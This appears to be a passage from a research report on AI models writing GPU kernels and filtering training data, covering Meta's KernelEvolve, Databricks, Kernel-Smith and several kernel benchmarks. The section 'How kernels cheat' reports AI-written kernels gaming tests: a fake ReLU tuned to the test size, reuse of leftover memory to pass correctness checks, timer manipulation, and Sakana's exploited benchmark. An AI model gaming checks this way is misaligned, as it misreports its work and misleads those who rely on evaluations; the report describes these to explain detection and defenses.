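AMD's chips can do this work. Zyphra, a smaller developer, trained on about 20 trillion tokens with the older MI300X, according to AMD. Keeping a large group of chips working together is hard enough that Zyphra's Millidge described many uninterrupted 48-hour runs as an achievement.

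Cheaper inference still helps training indirectly. Labs use inference to generate the model's attempts in reinforcement learning and to produce synthetic data. Moving customers' requests to new chips also frees the old ones for training. OpenAI calls this a flywheel, in which cheaper computing leads to better models, more revenue and then better infrastructure.

A leading lab may save only a modest amount directly from serving customers' requests more cheaply. Su estimated that running models would take about 60% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2026, but according to Downing, serving customers accounts for less than a third of Anthropic's computing bill. Making that part 20% cheaper would cut the total bill by less than 7%.

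### Who gains from cheaper porting

Moving a model to a new chip has a fixed cost, as does searching for faster code, so it pays off only for a buyer with a large enough computing bill. If the move takes 30 engineers six months, and each costs $500,000 a year, it costs $7.5 million. If the new chip does the same work for 10% less, the buyer breaks even with a computing bill of $75 million. If one engineer and an agent can do the move for $100,000, the break-even bill falls to $1 million.

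The speed of a port matters as well as its cost, because AMD plans to release new chips every year. A six-month port would use up half the time before the next generation arrives. If the port takes only weeks, the buyer can use the chip while it is still among the best available.

A chip buyer may gain even if it never switches, because Nvidia has less power over prices when customers can leave easily. Shan and colleagues argue in their AMD article that agents make CUDA less important and help AMD make up for having fewer engineers. But Nvidia can use agents too. Shan and colleagues also argue that Nvidia's advantage has moved to the harder problem of running one model across many machines, where AMD is still behind.

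The largest buyers can best use this freedom. They need more chips than any one supplier can easily provide, and they can negotiate terms that a small developer cannot. AMD's agreements with OpenAI and Meta give them rights to AMD shares. Shan and colleagues calculate that these could be worth about 105% of what the two pay for the chips, if they buy enough and AMD's share price reaches $600. Anthropic's agreement includes an investment of up to $5 billion from AMD, according to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era*.

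Large buyers also have more chips for testing. An agent that writes kernels has to run them, and one engineer may supervise dozens of agents at once. Even AMD lacks enough chips for this. Shan and colleagues put AMD's stable capacity for software development at less than a tenth of Nvidia's.

Smaller developers gain mainly from work that others publish. Most run models with open programs such as PyTorch and vLLM, so they benefit whenever someone makes those programs work well on another chip. A team of 2.5 engineers at SemiAnalysis used agents to fix faults and help get new models running on AMD chips the day the models were released. The team says this would have been impossible three to six months earlier.

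The leading labs contribute to this public software too. Anthropic and AMD are using Claude to speed up the development of ROCm, AMD's open alternative to CUDA. Katti said OpenAI believes it can share with everyone the tools it is inventing for AMD chips. AMD offers ROCm.ai, which helps agents such as Claude and Codex program its chips, and *GEAK V3*, its own agent for tuning kernels. One person used Claude Code to port a CUDA program to ROCm in 30 minutes, though Zuhair warns in *The Claude Code has managed to port NVIDIA CUDA backend to ROCm* that this may work only for simpler kernels.

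OpenAI has no plans to sell Jalapeño, so other developers cannot benefit directly from its kernels, though they may be able to repeat the method. Shan and colleagues expect labs with strong internal models to easily close any software lead. If they are right, Anthropic's years of practice with several kinds of chips will be less of an advantage than before, because a competitor with a model as capable as Mythos Preview could do much of the same work in days.

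## Meta and others: writing kernels with models they did not build

Developers that did not build the strongest models can still use them to write kernels, because the leading labs sell access to many of their models. They can also run a published search method with whatever model they have, or use kernels that others have released. Companies and university teams have done all three, and some report speedups as large as the leading labs' own.

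### Meta's KernelEvolve

KernelEvolve, Meta's agent for writing kernels, can use Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 as well as Meta's own Llama and CWM. *KernelEvolve* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the system as a whole, so it is unclear how much the outside models contributed compared with Meta's.

KernelEvolve mainly serves recommendation models, which predict, for example, how likely a person is to click on an ad. Meta has more than 1,500 of these for ads alone. They run on Nvidia and AMD GPUs and on MTIA, Meta's own accelerator. An expert needs two to eight weeks to write and tune one kernel for one kind of chip, and a new generation of chips arrives every 12 to 18 months.

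Sometimes no kernel exists for an operation. Ads models prepare their data with more than 200 small operations, such as sorting numbers into bands. If even one of these has no kernel for an accelerator, Meta may have to run that step on separate servers. This adds 10 to 20 milliseconds to a request that Meta has to answer in under 100, so even a mediocre kernel can be worth a lot.

An engineer specifies the operation, the chip and the goal, and KernelEvolve then searches for a kernel in much the same way as AlphaEvolve. Each working candidate gets a score:

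score = running time of the PyTorch version / running time of the new kernel

A candidate kernel that crashes or gives wrong answers scores zero. KernelEvolve stores the candidates as a tree, in which each new version branches off from an earlier one. The model may see the history of its own branch, compare neighbouring branches, or start with no history, which helps when the search is stuck.

One search took 300 steps to write a kernel for one-dimensional convolution, an operation that condenses a long record of a user's activity. Judging by their scores, the first drafts took about 0.5 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100, slower than the 0.34 milliseconds of PyTorch's own version. The best version took 0.15 milliseconds. Most of the gain came from merging steps. PyTorch ran five kernels, three of which only rearranged data, while the best version ran two.

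Liao and colleagues repeated this on other chips. They compared the results with PyTorch's standard version and with a common workaround that treats the data as two-dimensional to use better-tuned code.

| Chip | Speedup over PyTorch's standard version | Speedup over the workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 1.77x | 1.35x |
| Nvidia H100 | 2.30x | 1.62x |
| AMD MI300 | 1.75x | 1.25x |
| AMD MI350 | 2.54x | 1.06x |
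| MTIA v3 | 6.54x | 4.71x |

On the MI350, the new kernel is 2.5 times as fast as the standard version but only 6% faster than the workaround an experienced engineer would use. On MTIA, the gain is large whichever comparison is used, because the chip started with fewer well-tuned kernels.

These kernels are also specialized, because the search tunes them for the data sizes that Meta's models use. On one much larger size, the H100 kernel ran at half the speed of the workaround. Meta therefore keeps the standard code and switches to it wherever it is faster.

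### Teaching a model about a private chip

Public language models have not learned to program MTIA, because Meta's documentation for the chip is private. Without help, they write GPU code, which either fails to compile on MTIA or gives wrong answers. KernelEvolve makes up for this with a store of more than 100 documents. Some set rules, such as a ban on calling ready-made library code instead of writing a kernel. Others give general advice on debugging and tuning, or describe a particular chip.

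The system looks up documents during the search. If measurements show that a kernel is waiting for memory, the system adds pages about that chip's memory to the next prompt. If an MTIA kernel won't compile, it adds pages about MTIA's version of the programming language. These pages also describe special hardware, such as a circuit that computes a common function by looking up the answer in a table.

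KernelEvolve also records what worked and can start a new search from the best existing kernel for a similar operation. This is learning by doing, but much of the experience is stored in files, so Meta keeps it when an engineer leaves.

The system checks a candidate kernel by running it and the PyTorch version on the same inputs, in several sizes, and comparing the outputs. Meta's engineering post *KernelEvolve* (2026) calls this a check of "bitwise accuracy", which would mean an exact match, but Liao and colleagues describe a check that allows small numerical differences. The system's kernels passed the check for 160 basic operations on each of three chips. Google's experts went further and confirmed that AlphaEvolve's attention kernel was correct for every possible input.

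### What Meta gained

According to Meta, the new kernels let an ads model called Andromeda handle over 60% more requests on Nvidia GPUs, even though the model already used optimised code. They also sped up training of another ads model on MTIA by over 25%. Meta would therefore need about 38% fewer chips to handle the same requests, and 20% less time for the same training.

The training gain is far larger than the 1% Google saved on Gemini, and both figures are for a whole model. But Google was improving a kernel that experts had already tuned well, while ads models contain many unusual operations that nobody has had time to tune.

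Meta also reports that work that took experts weeks now takes hours. The chips needed for a search cost much less than the experts' time. Before Meta moved testing to a shared pool of accelerators, each step tied up a chip for 8 to 12 minutes, and the chip was idle for most of that time while the model wrote code. Even at that rate, 300 steps would take 40 to 60 chip-hours, or around $100 at $2 an hour. At $500,000 a year, an engineer would cost roughly $20,000 to $80,000 for two to eight weeks of work.

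This comparison omits two costs. The first is the cost of running the models, which is unknown because Liao and colleagues leave measuring tokens per kernel to future work. The second is the cost of building KernelEvolve, a large project with 39 listed contributors. Meta can spread that cost over thousands of kernels, but a small developer could not.

None of this directly makes Meta's next language model much cheaper. The researchers sped up some kernels for Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, but the production gains they report are in ads and recommendation. KernelEvolve is part of a larger system, described in Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026), that runs experiments on ads-ranking models. Meta's language models could benefit if ads need fewer chips, or if its engineers use the same search on language-model kernels.

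Meta is also trying to rely less on large models. It uses the records of its searches to train smaller models, rewarding them for writing faster kernels, and runs them on its own machines. Meta says the smaller models keep the optimisation ability of much larger ones, but the post gives no figures to support this.

### Small teams with rented models

*SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a University of Washington team with far fewer resources won prizes for three entries in a contest with 245 submissions. One entry took first place among kernels written entirely by agents for Gated DeltaNet, an alternative to standard attention that needs less computation. The team rented Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 and used them interchangeably, and no human wrote or edited any of the kernel code.

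Databricks, a data and AI company, worked on the same operation with a system called Proteus. *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* (Li, Khudia and Jin) reports kernels for Qwen 3.5 122B, an open-weight model, that run 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best ones in vLLM. The paper does not name the models that wrote the code or give the overall speedup for Qwen. In the one search it describes in detail, the first correct kernel was slower than the existing one, and the best was 1.6 times as fast, for one particular input size.

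The Databricks team had more trouble with measurement than with the search, which they had expected to be the hard part. One candidate looked fast because it reused compiled code left over from an earlier attempt. Another launched its work on the GPU as a single batch, while the code it was compared with launched each piece separately. Proteus now clears leftover code, times both sides in the same way, keeps some tests hidden, and flags speedups beyond what the chip can physically deliver.

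In one long run, the models spent most of their tokens finding and sorting through notes from earlier attempts instead of writing kernels. The team cut the notes down to short lessons, each describing a situation and what to do about it.

Proteus can write many drafts in parallel, but each one needs repeated tests on a real, otherwise idle GPU. Li and colleagues conclude that the system can work only as fast as they can confirm that its kernels are trustworthy. A better model might need fewer drafts, but it would not remove this limit.

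### Open search tools and Kernel-Smith

Developers can start from OpenEvolve, the public version of AlphaEvolve, instead of building their own search system. In *Kernel-Smith*, Du, Ge and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and the GPU maker MetaX adapted OpenEvolve to kernels and trained a model to work inside it. They collected 59,000 pieces of PyTorch code from public repositories and had DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an open-weight model, search for faster versions. They first trained their own model on more than 200,000 steps from those searches.

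Next, the team had Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro run 40 rounds of search on each problem in a smaller set and kept the steps that helped most. They then used reinforcement learning to train their own model on these steps, rewarding it for making a kernel faster than the one it was given. This trained it to make one good improvement at a time, as the search requires.

The team then gave several models 40 rounds each in the same search system on KernelBench, a public set of kernel-writing problems. Speedups are relative to PyTorch code that no compiler has optimised, an easier baseline to beat than the one Meta used.

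| Model | Correct | Speedup, easy problems | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel-Smith | 96.3% | 2.30x | 7.77x | 1.02x | 3.70x |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.7% | 2.30x | 6.89x | 1.14x | 3.44x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 2.14x | 5.83x | 2.02x | 3.33x |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 94.3% | 2.46x | 4.78x | 1.26x | 2.83x |

Kernel-Smith has the highest average because of the medium problems. On the hard ones, which involve whole blocks of a model, Claude's kernels were about twice as fast relative to PyTorch and more often correct. DeepSeek also beat Claude on average without any extra training, so a follower could have come close to Kernel-Smith's result with a free model and OpenEvolve.

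Two of Kernel-Smith's kernels are now part of public software for running language models. The one in SGLang made the step it performs 4.78 times as fast, but that step takes so little time that response time fell by less than 2% in all but one test, where it rose slightly. The one in LMDeploy made its step 1.36 times as fast and let DeepSeek-V3.2 produce 1.9% to 3% more tokens per second. By Amdahl's law, that step had taken roughly 7% to 11% of the running time. These whole-system gains are about the size of Google's 1%, and anyone who runs the software gets them for free.

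Other free tools use different search methods. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* wrote kernels that averaged 89% of the hardware limit on an H100 across 100 simple problems. AMD's *GEAK Agent-Driven Optimization of the DeepSeekV4 MLA Kernel* reports that the company's agent made DeepSeek V4 run more than twice as fast in one set-up on AMD chips.

### Recursive's published improvements

The start-up Recursive has an automated system that proposes ideas, tests them and uses the results to choose its next experiments. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports new records on three public benchmarks. The company also published material from the runs for others to inspect and build on.

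The SOL-ExecBench benchmark scores kernels by how close they come to the estimated hardware limit, which counts as 1.0. Recursive raised the best average score over 235 kernels from 0.699 to 0.754, closing 18% of the gap to 1.0. It also cut the record for training a small language model to a set quality from 79.7 seconds to 77.5.

The third benchmark allows five minutes of training on one GPU. Recursive's system reached a given quality about 1.3 times faster than the best result from a public project involving dozens of people and hundreds of agents. It combined many changes, including some to the model's design and short-term memory. A developer would still need to test these changes at larger scale before relying on them.

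Published improvements do not necessarily help trailing labs catch up, because the leading labs can use them too. A lab with more chips can also test more of these improvements at full scale.

### What a leading lab can withhold

A leading lab can keep its kernels secret, but followers may not lose much. A kernel suits one kind of chip and a limited range of data sizes, as Meta's convolution kernel shows. The lab also can't stop others from publishing their kernels, and a follower that uses widely used chips and open models will find many ready to use.

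Free tools such as OpenEvolve already provide the basic search method, so labs can no longer withhold it. They can still keep later refinements secret, but much of the difficulty that Meta and Databricks describe is in checking kernels and giving the model the right information, and a follower can work on both without a leading lab's help.

Access to its models is the easiest thing for a leading lab to withhold. The lab can refuse to serve a rival, restrict how the rival uses its models, or keep its best model for itself. OpenAI used a larger internal version of Codex for some of Jalapeño's kernels, so Codex customers at the time would not have had the same help.

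If one lab refused to sell access to its models, it would make little difference as long as others kept selling. Liao and colleagues designed KernelEvolve to work with different models, and Kamahori and colleagues switched freely between Anthropic's and OpenAI's. If every leading lab refused, followers would have to use open-weight models. On KernelBench, that would have worsened their results only slightly on average, but considerably on the hardest problems.

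The loss could be greater in work that requires more judgement. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents without internet access look for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models at choosing experiments, carrying them out and interpreting noisy results. None of the agents found a fundamentally new method, so the two models' advantage came from using known ideas well. A follower without access to such models would have the same published ideas but would need more of its own researchers' time to make them work.

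## What tests show about kernels written by models

Companies reported most of the speedups described so far, after choosing the kernels, timing them and deciding what to publish. Public benchmarks give every model the same problems and let outsiders check the scoring. On several of these benchmarks, models do much worse than the companies' results suggest, although one recent model has beaten expert code.

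### KernelBench

The benchmark that Kernel-Smith's developers used dates from February 2025, when Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *KernelBench*. It has 250 tasks at three levels:

- 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication
- 100 short chains of operations, which a good kernel can merge
- 50 whole models, such as the image-recognition network AlexNet

In each task, the model receives working PyTorch code and has to write a faster version. A script checks that both versions give the same answers on five random inputs and then times them. The score is the share of tasks with a correct kernel that beats the original by a set factor, p:

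fast_p = (tasks with a correct kernel more than p times as fast) / (all tasks)

Suppose a model writes correct kernels for 80 of 100 tasks, 30 of those kernels run faster than PyTorch, and 10 run more than twice as fast. Its fast₀ is 80%, its fast₁ is 30% and its fast₂ is 10%.

In early 2025, the best fast₁ scores on a first attempt were 12%, 36% and 12% at the three levels. When the models could see their errors and timings and try again, the best scores rose to 43%, 72% and 18%.

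In May 2026, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models for *KernelBench-Verified*. They gave each model five attempts per task, without feedback, and counted the best. GPT-5.5 wrote correct kernels for 98.4% of the tasks and was faster than PyTorch on 53%. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the later test allowed more attempts but used stricter checks and a faster baseline.

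GPT-5.5's correct kernels ran on average at 0.88 times the speed of the PyTorch code they were supposed to improve, and none of the other six models did better. Under KernelBench's original rules, GPT-5.5 would have scored 1.43.

### How the baseline changes the result

Most of that drop comes from one PyTorch setting. Nvidia's chips have circuits called tensor cores that multiply matrices much faster than the general-purpose ones. PyTorch does not fully use them for 32-bit numbers unless the programmer adds a line of code, though doing so reduces accuracy only slightly. With the setting off, a kernel can look faster than PyTorch just because it calls Nvidia's own library with the tensor cores on. Turning the setting on for PyTorch as well cut GPT-5.5's average on chains of operations from 1.67 to 0.88.

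The number format also affects the results. PyTorch uses the tensor cores automatically for 16-bit numbers, and GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63 on the same chains in that format. Matrix multiplication takes less time with 16-bit numbers, so merging the smaller steps around it saves a larger share of the total time.

Even this baseline is fairly easy to beat, because PyTorch runs each step separately unless the programmer turns on its compiler, which can merge steps. Zhang and colleagues left the compiler off and acknowledge that this favours the models.

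Compiling the baseline can also make it easier to beat. In the 2025 tests, DeepSeek R1 beat ordinary PyTorch on 12% of single operations but compiled PyTorch on 38%. Compiled code has a small fixed delay, and many of the tasks were so short that the delay outweighed the time saved by compiling. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* later made such tasks longer, including one that went from 0.013 milliseconds to about 7 milliseconds.

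A kernel that beats PyTorch would help someone who has nothing better. A company that already uses well-tuned kernels needs a comparison with those. *FastKernels* (2026) makes this comparison, using kernels from widely used inference software as its baseline.

### Production kernels and the hardware limit

*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Atrex-Bench, a benchmark from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The researchers recorded the kernels that ran while Alibaba served about 20 models on clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators. The benchmark contains 30 of these operations in 440 sizes. It weights each operation by its share of chip time, so one form of attention makes up 36% of the score.

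A kernel's score is the shortest time the hardware allows divided by the time the kernel takes. Yang and colleagues also compared the kernels with compiled PyTorch and with Alibaba's production code.

| Model | Correct | Share of hardware limit | Speed relative to compiled PyTorch | Speed relative to production code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 10.7% | 3.06x | 0.85x |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.0% | 5.9% | 2.29x | 0.99x |
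| Qwen3.7-Max | 84.8% | 4.7% | 1.10x | 0.19x |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.5% | 4.3% | 0.94x | 0.33x |
| GLM-5.1 | 46.2% | 1.5% | 0.97x | 0.33x |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.3% | 1.2% | 0.63x | 0.12x |

GPT-5.5's kernels are typically three times as fast as compiled PyTorch, but 15% slower than the code Alibaba already runs. Weighted by chip time, they reach about a tenth of the hardware limit.

Claude Opus 4.7 came closer than GPT-5.5 to matching production code on a typical operation, but it reached a much smaller share of the hardware's maximum speed. It did well on operations limited by memory bandwidth. On operations limited by arithmetic, which take up the most chip time, its median kernel reached 0.9% of the maximum, compared with 7.4% for GPT-5.5.

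The test was especially hard because the models had to write in FlyDSL, a language that barely appears in their training data, and their kernels ran on a non-Nvidia chip that Alibaba does not name. This makes the test more like Meta's work on its private MTIA chip than like tuning a familiar Nvidia kernel. Production code can also fall well short of the limit. Alibaba's own kernel reached only 36% of it on one attention task.

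### Kernels that run on several chips

Together AI's *ParallelKernelBench* (2026) tests whether models can write kernels that pass results between chips, as training a large model requires. Its 87 problems come from public code, and each starts from a standard version that combines PyTorch with Nvidia's communication library.

GPT-5.5, the best model, solved 28 problems on its first attempt, and 22 of those kernels beat the standard version. With three attempts per problem, it solved 36 and beat the standard version on 27. The stronger models' kernels usually compiled but often gave wrong answers or left the chips waiting for one another forever. According to Together AI, the hard part is working out which chip holds which data and in what order the chips must communicate.

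One of the successful kernels took 87.9 microseconds, 3.6 times as fast as the standard version, which took 320.6. The hardware limit was about 5 microseconds, so the kernel still ran at less than 6% of the maximum possible speed.

The models also produced a few fast kernels for operations that had no optimised public version. One of these speeds up a step in NeMo-RL, Nvidia's software for reinforcement learning. A lab could use such a kernel directly in post-training. But all the problems involve chips within a single machine, and a large training run has to coordinate many machines.

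### Newer models and expert code

Neither Alibaba nor Together AI reports results for GPT-6 Astra, but Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested it for *D2K-Bench*. They gave five models 26 tasks on Nvidia's B200, with up to 350 turns to write, test and revise each kernel, and compared the results with expert kernels from software such as vLLM. A kernel as fast as the first correct one that Claude Fable 5 wrote scores 1.0, and a failed task scores 0.5.

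| Kernels from | Score without expert guidance | Score with expert guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.38 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.31 | 2.01 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| Human experts | 2.33 | |
| PyTorch | 0.056 | |

Without guidance, GPT-6 Astra wrote kernels that were on average 15% faster than the experts'. The other four models reached only 50% to 59% of the experts' score. Yet even Kimi K3 scored about 20 times as high as PyTorch, so a large speedup over PyTorch is weak evidence of expert-level performance.

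Astra's kernels may have done better partly because the agents could tune them for the exact sizes in the test, while the expert code came from software that has to handle many other sizes. Still, the result makes it more plausible that AI-written code beat the work of OpenAI's own experts on Jalapeño.

The earlier benchmarks may also understate what the best model can now do. No model in the Alibaba test matched production code on the typical operation, but Astra has now outperformed comparable code on a familiar chip. Some of the 26 tasks involve communication between chips, and the three strongest models solved all of those. But the models had hundreds of turns, and there were far fewer such tasks than in ParallelKernelBench. Nobody has tested whether Astra would do as well in an unfamiliar language like FlyDSL.

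D2K-Bench does not report how close the kernels came to the hardware limit, because a better method can change the limit itself. For example, one task comes from Muon, a method for calculating how to adjust a model's parameters during training. The PyTorch version does ten multiplications involving a large rectangular matrix. The experts' version does most of the calculation on a smaller square matrix and needs only four large multiplications, plus some extra small ones. Both versions give the same answer, apart from rounding.

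Some kernels that changed the method in this way ran faster than the "limit" calculated from the PyTorch code. Li, Jiang and colleagues tried the scoring formula from SOL-ExecBench, the benchmark on which Recursive set a record, and got some scores above 1 and some below 0.

### How kernels cheat

A kernel can also appear to beat the limit because it has not done the work. Some cheats reuse stored results. For example, a test may first compute the right answer with PyTorch and then release the memory that held it. If the new kernel's output goes in the same memory, the kernel can pass without doing anything, because the right answer is still there.

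Other kernels skip work that the test does not require. ReLU, a common operation, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. KernelBench tested it only on positive numbers, so GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged and appeared 374 times as fast as PyTorch. The kernel did this only when the input was exactly the size used in the test, and otherwise ran a real ReLU kernel.

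Kernels can also exploit the timer to appear faster than they are. A GPU can work through several queues of instructions at once, so a kernel may put its work in one queue while the timer measures another.

In the best-known case, the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced in February 2025 that its AI CUDA Engineer had found kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that a Twitter user then examined some of the kernels and found that the system had used a memory exploit to avoid the correctness check. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company confirmed this, apologised, and said the system had also found other loopholes in the benchmark's tasks.

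Sakana's revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, appeared that September. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran their system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13x, which fell to 1.49x when they removed the tasks with loopholes. Some of the kernels that exploited loopholes had shown false speedups of 50x to 120x. The company's project page now carries the revised paper's summary, without the original figures.

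### Checks against false speedups

One simple check compares a kernel's time with the hardware limit. An H100 can do at most 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit format. Multiplying the two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in the earlier example takes 137 billion operations, so it needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. A shorter time suggests a mistake or a cheat, but it could mean a better method, as Muon shows, so someone has to read the code.

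Testers also vary the inputs. Lange and colleagues built a benchmark that tries several input settings and includes the backward calculations needed for training. Zhang and colleagues ran each kernel on the original numbers, on numbers three times as large and a hundred times smaller, and on negative numbers, which exposed the fake ReLU.

These tests also caught honest mistakes. One of GPT-5.5's kernels calculated variance with a fast formula that is accurate for the original inputs but less accurate for numbers that are larger or close to zero. On single operations, the extra tests lowered GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.37x to 1.17x.

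Two models then read the code of the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch. Both flagged the same six, and a manual review found cheating in four of them. That is less than 1% of the 453, though the models may have missed some.

Repairing faulty tasks removes other loopholes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, retested KernelBench for *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) and excluded 43 tasks, some because their output hardly varied from one test to the next. The Stanford lab has since repaired or replaced many faulty tasks. Zhang and colleagues found three more faulty tasks, whose correct answer is always zero, so a kernel that returned only zeros could appear 30 to 200 times as fast as PyTorch.

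Alibaba's benchmark hides each operation's origin and hardware limit from the models, so they cannot look up the original kernel or aim for a known score. It also measures the share of running time spent in code written in the required language, which was only 43.8% for Qwen3.7-Max. Much of the rest was spent in PyTorch or in kernels the chip's maker had already written. Such answers are correct but show little about the model's ability to write kernels.

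No set of checks has ended the cheating. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues describe entries in live kernel contests that manipulated the timer or achieved physically impossible scores, and a filter they built to catch them. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab warns that new exploits, often harder to detect, appear after each fix, and recommends inspecting the code behind any high score. Sakana's public archive of about 30,000 kernels needs the same inspection. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used the archive for comparison, but first reviewed the fastest kernel for each problem and moved to the next if that one cheated or merely called PyTorch.

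### Why companies report better results

A company can choose which kernels to work on and which results to use. Suppose a model rewrites two kernels that each take an hour, making one twice as fast and the other half as fast. The benchmark average, a geometric mean, is 1.0, which looks like no gain. The company would use the new version of the first kernel and keep the old version of the second, so the total time would fall from 2 hours to 1.5.

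None of these benchmarks measures how much a lab gains by using a model's kernel only where it beats the standard code, but the KernelBench results suggest the gain could be large. GPT-5.5's kernels beat PyTorch on 53% of tasks, even though their average speedup was below 1.0. Meta benefits in the same way when it switches back to standard code wherever that is faster.

Longer searches also help, up to a point. In the 2025 KernelBench tests, DeepSeek V3 beat PyTorch on 4% of chained operations with one attempt and 37% with 100. But on one group of 34 convolution tasks, 100 attempts produced no correct kernels. On ParallelKernelBench, Gemini 3 Pro solved 24 problems in one attempt and 35 when it could test and revise its code, with little improvement after about 20 rounds. In Alibaba's test, DeepSeek V4 Pro generated more than five times as much text as GPT-5.5 but did far worse.

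D2K-Bench is the clearest test of how much expert knowledge helps, because each model did every task both with and without guidance. The guidance explained the main idea behind the expert's kernel, how data should move and which low-level techniques to use, but left out the code. It raised the five models' average score from 1.46 to 1.95 and brought Claude Opus 4.8 almost level with the experts. Knowing a good design helps, but a lab working on a new operation may not have one yet.

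At list prices, guidance raised the cost of running Claude Opus 4.8 from about $24 to about $32 per task. These figures leave out the chips and the experts' time, but they suggest that running the models need not be expensive. Meta did not report this cost for KernelEvolve.

Yang and colleagues tested Atrex-Kernel-Agent, which combines stored knowledge with search. It measures what is slowing a kernel down, consults a library of 298 example kernels and 244 documents, makes one kind of change and tests the result. When it stops making progress, it starts a fresh agent with some of its notes hidden, so that earlier failures don't keep the new agent from trying similar ideas.

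Researchers tested the method with two models on three operations. Without it, all six kernels were slower than Alibaba's production code, and some took more than 20 times as long. With it, all six were 6% to 31% faster.

This evidence is promising but limited. The researchers tested one size of each operation and timed each kernel in a single run. They did not measure the effects of the library and the search separately. For one operation, the library already contained an example kernel of the same type, which the agent adapted.

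Extra verification keeps false speedups out of a company's results and faulty kernels out of its products, but it doesn't make a correct kernel faster. The benchmarks show why verification matters, but they cannot show whether any particular company checks enough.

The two tests of expert knowledge have different implications for followers. Guidance raised the scores of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol by more than half, but those of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 by less than a fifth, so written advice may help strong models most. With Alibaba's full system, however, Qwen3.7-Max went from far behind Claude Opus 4.7 to within about 16% of its speed on all three operations. A follower with good examples and careful testing may therefore make up for much of the difference between models, at least on operations similar to ones that experts have already solved.

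## Filtering and extracting training text with models

A computer can test a kernel in seconds by checking its output and timing it, but there is no test that fast for training text. To learn whether some pages improve a model, a developer has to train one model with them and another without them, which is far too slow to repeat for billions of pages. Developers therefore use models to judge the pages, and occasionally train small models to check that the judgements help.

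### Grading a sample and scoring the rest

FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset from the company Hugging Face, shows the standard method in full. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how they selected it from 15 trillion tokens of English web text that had already passed simple rules and the removal of duplicates:

1. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, graded 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 against a written rubric. A page earned one point for basic information on an educational topic, a third if it was coherent and introduced key concepts from school, and a fifth if it was outstanding teaching material.
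2. The team used 410,000 of these grades to train a quality classifier, and held back the other 50,000 to test it.
3. The classifier scored all 15 trillion tokens, and the team kept the pages that scored at least 3. That left 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9%.

The rubric asks about school-level teaching because the team wanted to stop Llama from favouring highly technical pages, such as summaries of research papers.

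Labs use two models to save money. Suppose a strong model costs $1 per million tokens. Grading all 15 trillion tokens would cost $15 million, more than five times the $2.75 million cost of training Olmo 3. Grading 500,000 pages of 1,000 tokens each would cost $500. The FineWeb-Edu classifier needed 6,000 hours on H100 chips to score the whole corpus, which adds $12,000 at $2 an hour. The total would be $12,500, with the strong model accounting for 4% of it.

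At these prices, even a small developer can afford to grade the sample with an expensive model. With a model 25 times as expensive, grading the sample would cost $12,500 and grading the whole corpus would cost $375 million.

Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each dataset. Filtering raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. The model trained on the filtered text reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while one trained on Matrix, another public dataset, needed about 300 billion to match it. That would be a compute multiplier of nearly 8x, but only on an exam that tests the kind of knowledge the rubric scores highly.

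Meta had already used the method privately. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used Llama 2 to judge whether web pages met a written description of quality, then trained a much smaller model on those judgements to score pages for Llama 3's training data. Meta also used Llama 2 to label pages for training classifiers that find code and mathematical reasoning. It tested several versions of the filter but gave no results for them, so Llama 2's contribution is unknown. Comparing Llama 3 with Llama 2 doesn't isolate that contribution, because Llama 3 also had about eight times as much training text and its largest model used almost 50 times the compute.

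### A simpler filter that did better

A good filter may not need a language model to judge each page. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and compared ways of filtering it, using the same training recipe each time. The scores below are averages across 22 tasks for models with 1.4 billion parameters, scaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

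| How the team chose pages | Score |
|---|---|
| Simple rules and removal of duplicates only | 27.5 |
| Also keeping pages that many others link to | 26.1 |
| Also asking a language model whether each page is helpful | 28.6 |
| Also keeping pages that a small model finds easy to predict | 29.0 |
| Also using a fastText classifier | 30.2 |

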